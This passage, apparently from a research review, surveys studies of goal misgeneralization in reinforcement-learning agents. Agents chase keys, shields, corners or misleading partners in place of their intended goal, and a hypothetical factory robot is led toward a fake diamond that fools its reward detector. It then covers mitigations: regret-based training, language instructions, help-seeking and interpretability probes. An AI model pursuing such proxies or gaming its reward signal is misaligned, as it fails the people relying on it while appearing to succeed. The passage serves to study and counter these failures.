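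In the keys-and-chests game, the agent learned to collect keys, although only opening chests earns reward. Each chest takes one key to open, and the key is used up. In a training level with, say, three keys and six chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that goes after every key it can find does very well. In a level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, and collecting them delays the remaining reward. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

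Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it collects them more often than it opens chests, and so gets more frequent feedback from them. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, but it does show that a proxy can be a step toward the written goal, not only a feature that happens to appear next to it.

### Shields and misleading guides

Shah and colleagues built a cleaner example of the same pattern. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five monsters and five shields. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are therefore worth collecting only while monsters remain.

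The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and then tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields afterward, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the monster-free phase and behaved almost identically to the 200-step group.

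The 25-step agents had information that could have distinguished the two goals, since they received points for eating apples but never for shields. But valuing shields for their own sake barely reduced their reward in training, so there was little pressure against it. The agents' behaviour was somewhere between the intended policy and always treating shields as better than apples, which suggests that a learned goal can be partly right.

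The other case comes from a system that researchers had built for a different purpose. An agent in a 3D world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a bot scripted to visit the spheres in the correct order. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

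Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, kept losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. But every partner in training had been reliable, so it had never needed to use that information to judge one. Its training also included a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner especially easy to follow.

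Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that the examples are therefore weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The same applies to Langosco and colleagues' examples. Other researchers had already suggested the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game as ways to produce this kind of failure. The agent that followed its partner is somewhat better evidence because nobody built it to fail, although the researchers still had to think of a partner that would mislead it.

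### Agents trained on coloured shapes

In each of these experiments, agents learned a proxy for their reward, but none of the experiments gives a way to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to predict this by training many agents in a setting where they could vary the goal systematically.

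The agents move around mazes on an 8-by-8 grid. During training, each maze contains one goal object, which is a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring, so there are 12 possible goals. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 points for every other step. An episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal. For example, one agent trained on a blue diamond first and a red cross second. They left out blue goals in the second stage because blue and red play equivalent roles in the agent's input. The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

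For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, giving 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither. The reward function doesn't determine what an agent trained on red crosses should do when it meets a green ring and a blue plus. Such an agent could plausibly have wandered about or chosen differently each time.

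In fact the agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young checked this with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every object gets a score V for a given agent, and the predicted chance that the agent picks object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

An object with a 200-point lead over another has a 76% chance of being chosen. The scores cannot represent circular preferences, such as choosing crosses over rings, rings over pluses and pluses over crosses. The researchers calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure is an average over a larger set of agents, including some trained with an irrelevant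 second object in the maze.

An agent would be coherent in this sense if each colour and shape attracted it with a fixed strength, even if it did no planning and had no idea what it was trying to achieve. But this coherence does mean that the agents' behaviour in new situations has enough structure for someone to study what produced it.

Shape generally had a stronger effect than colour on the agents' preferences. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, and agents trained on black objects tended to rely on shape. The preferred feature depended on the particular combination of shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds.

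Agents trained in two stages also generally kept their goals from the first stage. The agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward since the first stage ended. The last reward function an agent trained on was therefore not enough to determine even roughly what it would pursue.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's attraction to that feature grew stronger and its attraction to the new feature stayed weak. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up more attracted to red, and much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Going to red things already worked, so training put less pressure on the agent to learn about the new shape. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the result considerably when the goals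 shared a feature, but otherwise made little difference.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young call their simple model of this process *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how those numbers would change if training adjusted them directly.

Write φ for a list of ten entries that describes an object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The ten changing numbers are *w*, and S is a fixed table that represents how readily the agent learns about each feature. The value of an object is

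$$v = \varphi \cdot S w$$

In a maze with only that object, the model gives the agent a probability σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v) of reaching it. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are in the ratio e^{v_1} : e^{v_2} : 1.

Training in the model raises the probability of reaching the goal. It also includes a bonus for randomness, with a weight τ, which stops the probability from going all the way to 1 and stands in for the fact that real agents are imperfect. The resulting gradient is

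$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\varphi$$

The last factor determines the direction of every update, and it depends only on the features of the goal. The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so the model keeps adding value to the goal's features until the goal as a whole is worth 1/τ, and then stops. If training runs to that point, the value of any other object φ′ changes by

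$$\Delta v' = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v\right)\frac{\varphi' \cdot S S^{\top} \varphi}{\varphi \cdot S S^{\top} \varphi}$$

where *v* is the goal's value before the stage begins. The bracket is the amount of value still missing, and the fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal from the network's point of view. The table SSᵀ contains these similarities. On its diagonal are the strengths of the individual features: 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

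The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so a goal ends up with a value of about 1.43. Putting the fitted numbers into the equation, and starting from zero for simplicity, gives these feature values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the agent that mostly pursued crosses and the one that mostly pursued red. The third row shows why the cross stays weak. After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the second stage needs to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43. About a third of that goes to red and two thirds to the cross. The second stage contains no diamonds, so it does little to reduce their value. In this simplified calculation, a red diamond ends up worth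 1.67, more than the red cross the agent was just trained on.

Brown and Young note that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which describes a similar effect called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all agents: 55 in the table S, plus τ and a common starting value for *w*. To fit and test it, the researchers added agents trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze, for a total of 298 agents. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

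| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Same model, last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Same model, all stages, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row is the lowest error possible for a model that adds separate values for colour and shape. Latent policy gradients closes 89% of the gap between the equal-probability baseline and that minimum, using only the agent's training history. On training histories left out of the fitting, the error rose only slightly, to 0.153. When the researchers fitted the model only to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

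The model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of pairs that weren't close to a tie. This fell to 79.0% when the test left out episodes where the agent reached neither object, to isolate the choice between the two. The drop suggests that part of the model's success comes from predicting how often an agent will reach either object. The order of training contributes very little to the overall fit, since ignoring it raises the error by only 0.002. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet capture order effects fully.

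This is the most direct evidence so far that people can predict an agent's proxy from how it was trained. But the researchers had to observe many agents of the same kind before they could estimate how strongly each feature attracts them. They used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and they deliberately created almost all of the ambiguity in the agents' goals. If an agent has only ever seen red crosses on their own, its training doesn't distinguish between a reward for the color and a reward for the shape.

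### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour when colour and shape conflicted, but shape usually had the stronger effect in Brown and Young's mazes. At least one of these results would be surprising if networks had a general bias towards colour or towards shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), published between the two, explains part of the difference by examining the input to the agent in the yellow-line maze. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the network receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide, and the objects occupy one to four coloured pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased lines about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The red line that the agent was supposedly rejecting was therefore often missing from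 its input, and when the line was present, its shape was barely visible.

The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simpler maze, a 5-by-5 grid in which both objects were always visible. Most of the agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line.

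They attribute this to the network receiving colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the green grid has trouble seeing a red line and goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green instead, the agent can see both objects and may go to the line. An apparent preference for colour or shape could therefore depend on which grid the agent learned to use, and that can change with the random seed.

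This explanation is incomplete too. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The researchers also trained agents on a red line against black, where only the red grid contains information about the line, so they expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

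Brown and Young's agents saw each object at 16 by 16 pixels, which is enough to distinguish a cross from a ring. Their red, green and blue objects each used a single colour grid, so they didn't overlap the way yellow does. The network architecture was also different. With this many differences, the two results don't contradict each other, but it isn't clear which difference matters most. Brown and Young also found that agents chose red over the diamond but the cross over red, which is a further reason to doubt any general rule about colour and shape.

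When the reward function is "reach the yellow line", what an agent learns to pursue depends partly on the size of the image, how the computer encodes yellow and the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed. Exactly one was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young used a single seed for each training history, so they could not check directly for such outliers, although their main findings are averages over many agents.

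## Whether more varied training makes agents learn the written goal

Training a CoinRun agent on more levels does not help it learn to pursue the coin if the coin is in the same place every time, but Langosco and colleagues got much better results by moving the coin in just 2% of levels. So variety is useful when it includes situations where the written goal and another goal, such as reaching the coin's usual place, require different actions.

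In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how common those situations need to be and tested training methods that search for them.

### Measuring what a proxy costs

The main example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for reaching the cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to both is the same, so training does not favor either goal. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns no points if the cheese is somewhere else.

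But a mouse can also score nothing because walls surround the cheese. *Regret* separates these cases. It is the gap between the best score that any policy could get on a level and the score that the agent's policy gets. For a policy π on a level θ,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where V is the average score. Ignoring the small discount for longer paths, a mouse that always goes to the corner has these regrets:

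| Level | Best possible score | The mouse's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How ordinary training can miss the proxy

Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider every policy whose average score is within some tolerance ε of the best. Scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and suppose that on each of these levels a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall more than C short of the best score. They prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

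$$V(\pi;\text{train}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{train}) - \varepsilon$$

$$V(\pi;\text{deploy}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\text{deploy}) - \beta C$$

that also pursues the proxy as well as possible after deployment. In words, if distinguishing levels are no more frequent than the tolerated shortfall, a policy that pursues the proxy can count as near-optimal.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. The policy loses nothing on levels where the proxy and the written goal agree, and at most 1 point on each of the others. This lowers its average by at most α, which is within the tolerance.

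Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of 200 training levels, and an agent counts as near-optimal if its average score is within 1% of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.995 points out of a possible 1, which is only 0.5% short, so it counts as near-optimal. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the same mouse scores zero.

The theorem shows that training could settle on this policy, but not how likely that is, because it includes no model of the network's inductive bias. The problem can also remain after distinguishing levels become more common than the tolerance. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 level out of 50, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 2%, which exceeds the tolerance, but a mouse that ignores the cheese in only half of those levels loses 1%, which is within it.

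### Choosing levels by regret

*Minimax regret* training adds an adversary, an algorithm that selects the levels where the current policy has the most regret. Training then updates the policy to minimize its worst-case regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, levels with the cheese in the corner produce no regret, so the adversary keeps selecting levels with the cheese elsewhere for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese. The designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is, since any proxy that lowers the agent's reward on some level produces regret there.

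Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out the problem within the space of levels that the adversary can choose from. If

$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\theta} G(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon$$

then, for every possible mix Λ of those levels,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and so on any mix of levels. With a tolerance of 1%, the mouse that always goes to the corner fails because its worst-case regret is 1, however rarely the cheese was moved in the original mix. Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every mix has worst-case regret of at most ε.

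The theorem guarantees a high score, whatever the agent's reason for earning it. An agent with a collection of separate habits that get it to the cheese on every level would satisfy the theorem. So would an agent that pursues reward itself, which is one reason reward-seeking may survive varied training.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse only has time to open one. The best it can do is pick at random, which gives a regret of 0.5. Minimax regret then gives the mouse no reason to get its regret below 0.5 on any other level, so a mouse that ignores moved cheese half the time could still be optimal by this standard. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning can stagnate for this reason, and proposed a refined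 objective under which the agent keeps improving on the remaining levels.

An adversary that looks for low scores instead of high regret tends to choose impossible levels, because those give the lowest scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, for most training mixes the mouse had no route to the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The resulting agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner.

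### Results in three mazes

The researchers compared the methods in three small mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The first is the corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and touching the dish but not the cheese ends the episode without reward. The third has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

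Ordinary training, called *domain randomization*, draws each level at random from the mix. The simpler of the two regret-based methods, PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the mix, estimates the agent's regret on them, stores those with the highest regret and trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could create more distinguishing levels from any that ACCEL had already found.

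Calculating regret requires the best possible score on a level, which designers usually don't know. In practice, regret can be estimated from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact best score with a path-finding algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze.

| Maze | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
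|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

The agents that failed still scored well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. Their failures were therefore goal misgeneralization rather than general incompetence.

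ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000. At that share, ordinary training would draw only about 16 distinguishing levels among the roughly 1.6 million it uses in the corner maze. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also have to play levels to estimate regret.

The keys-and-chests failure came from the regret estimate. Suppose the agent could open three chests on a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is about two chests. High scores rarely happen by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary failed to pick the levels the agent most needed. ACCEL seems to have made this worse by filling the store with copies of the wrong levels.

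Regret-based training also failed when it had no way to reach a distinguishing level. If the training mix contained none, PLR⊥ and the main version of ACCEL had none to amplify, but a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still worked. Some agents also did badly with the cheese in particular positions, despite doing well with it elsewhere in the same maze.

Training for longer is a partial substitute. When the dish was apart from the cheese in 0.1% of levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to optimal and so lower the tolerance. At smaller shares, ordinary training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

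The share needed also depends on how easily the network can learn the proxy. The researchers gave the dish six layers of the agent's input and the cheese only one, to make the dish more prominent. When each had one layer, every method was fairly robust even at small shares. So there is no reason to expect the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, or any other fixed percentage, to work in general.

These experiments included the distinguishing levels from the start of training. Adding them later might work less well, because Brown and Young found that goals from early training persisted through a second stage. Their agents also pursued more kinds of object when the training goals had included more colours and shapes, so variety can broaden what an agent pursues instead of narrowing it to the latest written goal.

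### Which goals meet the assumptions

Minimax regret training requires that the designer can generate situations that distinguish the written goal from a proxy, and that the reward is correct in those situations. CoinRun's original level generator doesn't meet the first condition, because an agent that runs right and survives has no regret on any level the generator can produce. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover levels where the coin has been moved. The designer has to think of varying the coin's position, but doesn't have to identify "run right" as the proxy.

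*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes handing part of this work to a language model, which looks for scenarios where the agent might fail and gives feedback on its behaviour there. This could catch proxies that a designer overlooks, but the feedback has to be right in unusual situations.

Many goals inside software meet both conditions. A maze program can put cheese anywhere and can always check whether the mouse has reached it. The rules of Go determine the correct result of any finished game, and self-play supplies varied positions. Even getting a diamond in Minecraft meets both conditions, because the game can generate as many worlds as training needs and records exactly what the player is carrying.

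For a physical diamond, the reward has to come from some kind of detector. Suppose a factory robot earns a point whenever the detector registers a diamond, and someone finds a fake that fools it. Training needs a situation that distinguishes "make diamonds" from "make the detector register a diamond", such as a choice between a real diamond and the fake. The goal is as short as before, but the reward is wrong in that situation because the detector registers both. Choosing the fake therefore produces no regret, and if the fake is quicker to make, a regret-based adversary would push the robot towards it.

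A reward function that a network has learned from human examples can fail in a similar way. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper, warns that such a function may assign arbitrary or misleading values to situations unlike its training examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in those cases.

Some goals can be rewarded reliably, but there is no practical way to generate varied situations for training. An accountant can check whether a company made more money over ten years, but nobody can run thousands of different decades to train an agent. A simulation would help only to the extent that it included situations where a proxy for profit diverges from actual profit.

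### Stating the task in words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite another remedy, describing the task to the agent in ordinary language. In the yellow-line maze, for example, a sentence could have specified whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things. But the network has to learn to use the sentence, and it may not need to if it can tell what to do from the scene alone.

Tests in 2026 on robots controlled by *vision-language-action models* suggest that this happens often. These models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so the tests show more about how instructions affect a learned policy than about reward. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained on images alone succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. The scenes almost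 determined the task, so training did little to make a model use the instructions.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robots with new combinations of position and colour. One model, GR00T-N1.6, followed instructions about top and bottom perfectly but got colour instructions right only 5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It had learned a new proxy that linked the word "red" in the instruction to a movement, such as reaching down, regardless of where the red object was.

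Other robots rely on visual cues instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that small differences in camera position or background between demonstrations can reveal which task the robot is supposed to do. It proposes an extra training objective that makes those cues less reliable, to encourage the model to use the instruction. Changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same is also a good test of whether a robot uses the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several studies in which robots kept doing the familiar task when the instruction changed or disappeared.

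Language can therefore specify a goal more precisely than a score does, but training still needs situations that distinguish the intended goal from others. The robot has to see the same scene with different instructions, and the same instruction in different scenes, or it can learn to ignore either the instruction or the scene.

### Asking for help

An agent that might have learned the wrong goal could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then ran it on levels where the coin had been moved. There it could ask a second agent, trained on such levels, to choose its next action. In one group of methods, the first agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take.

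Help improved the results even when the agent rarely asked for it. But the agent usually asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as the best method for detecting unusual observations. If the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, as the evidence suggests, a coin in the wrong place wouldn't make the agent more uncertain.

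The researchers trained a separate controller on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask for help, to see how much better the timing could be. The version that saw the raw image outperformed every other method. It asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. However, a designer who can train on those levels could use them to teach the agent the right goal instead.

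Later tests found similar difficulties in other settings. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control to an expert, across 19 environments that included games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over control at random was often competitive. In many environments, a controller trained on the test conditions did far better.

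Language models can ask questions in words, but they also have trouble judging when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop had to be. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

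The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking relevant questions that filled the gaps. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. This is encouraging evidence that training can improve a model's judgement about when to ask. It is less clear that such training would help an agent that has learned the wrong goal. A model can notice that nobody has defined a quick pit stop, but an agent that has learned to run to the right may reach the end of the level without encountering anything it needs to ask about.

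## What researchers found inside trained agents

Researchers can also look for a goal inside a trained network. This is worth trying because behaviour in training often fits more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization.

Even a well-chosen test of behaviour can be hard to interpret. An agent that walks away from the cheese may be pursuing something else, or it may have misjudged where the cheese is. In principle, behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent pursues it optimally, generalizes perfectly and sees everything relevant. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that agents built on language models are unlikely to meet those conditions, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

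Researchers can measure a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. One method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict some fact from the activations. Another is to change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently. The second method matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the task requires no planning.

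### A maze agent drawn to both the cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined one of the corner-maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters.

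The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the agent had to choose, at some "decision square", between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The larger each of these three distances was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

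The model eliminated a little over a third of the errors, so the agent's choice was only partly predictable. The third feature, straight-line distance, is odd because walls make it irrelevant to reaching the cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving the feature out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and when they fitted the model to 13 agents with training regions of different sizes, the feature had no effect in three of them and the opposite effect in one.

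Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. A simpler description might also fit these statistics, in which the cheese and the corner both attract the agent and the cheese's pull weakens with distance. That description would resemble Brown and Young's model, in which each colour and shape attracts an agent with a certain strength.

### Finding and moving the cheese signal

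About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to an area of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels with the cheese in different places in the maze and found 11 that tracked its location.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze, and the swap should make no difference when the two locations match. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information.

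A broader version of the test gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese locations were random and 0.88% when they matched. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.5–0.6%. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a larger gap if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. But a small average is not very surprising, because from most squares in a maze the first step towards one location is also the first step towards another.

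In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set it, in channel 55, to a large positive value at the position corresponding to a place they had chosen in the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer towards places far from its usual route to the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the chosen place, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

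To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the average probability of a correct move along the shortest path to each square:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here *t* is the number of steps, and a_i is the correct move at step *i*. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would complete a 10-step path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so parts of the network outside these 11 channels must also carry information about the cheese.

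### What the maze network learned from a one-line reward

Editing a channel may be more like showing the agent fake cheese than like changing its goal. In another experiment that supports this reading, Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was choosing its moves. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to seek cheese, though it might have if the difference represented the strength of that goal.

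The researchers made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it strengthened the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate inside the network.

The reward function was one line that gave the agent 10 points for reaching the cheese. Training produced an attraction to the cheese, an attraction to the corner, and at least 11 partly redundant channels that signal where the cheese is. A researcher who found only those channels could have concluded that the agent had learned the written goal. That would have been partly right, but the agent had also learned to head for the corner, and it followed this proxy in many of the mazes where the two goals conflicted.

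The CoinRun agents of Trinh and Nguyen, by contrast, showed signs of not representing the coin at all. Their coin was always at the end of the level, whereas the maze agent had to find cheese within a small region. Maze agents trained with cheese only in the top-right square, or the top-right 2-by-2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner. So a little variety in training seems to have been enough to make the network detect cheese, but not to remove its attraction to the corner.

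### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

The maze agent could be responding to cues one step at a time, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that represents whole routes in advance. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

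This agent's network, a type called DRC, has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. The agent has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that the network might record two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. A probe gives each value *k* a score

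$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where *g* is the list of 32 activations at that square in one layer and w_k is a list of learned weights. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. It predicted the agent's later moves far better than a similar probe that saw only the board. Giving the probe the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's own position.

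When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes a route turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it. The process resembles *parallel bidirectional search*, which works from both ends until the two halves meet. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the search were still running.

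To test whether the plans cause the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's own weights to the activations,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

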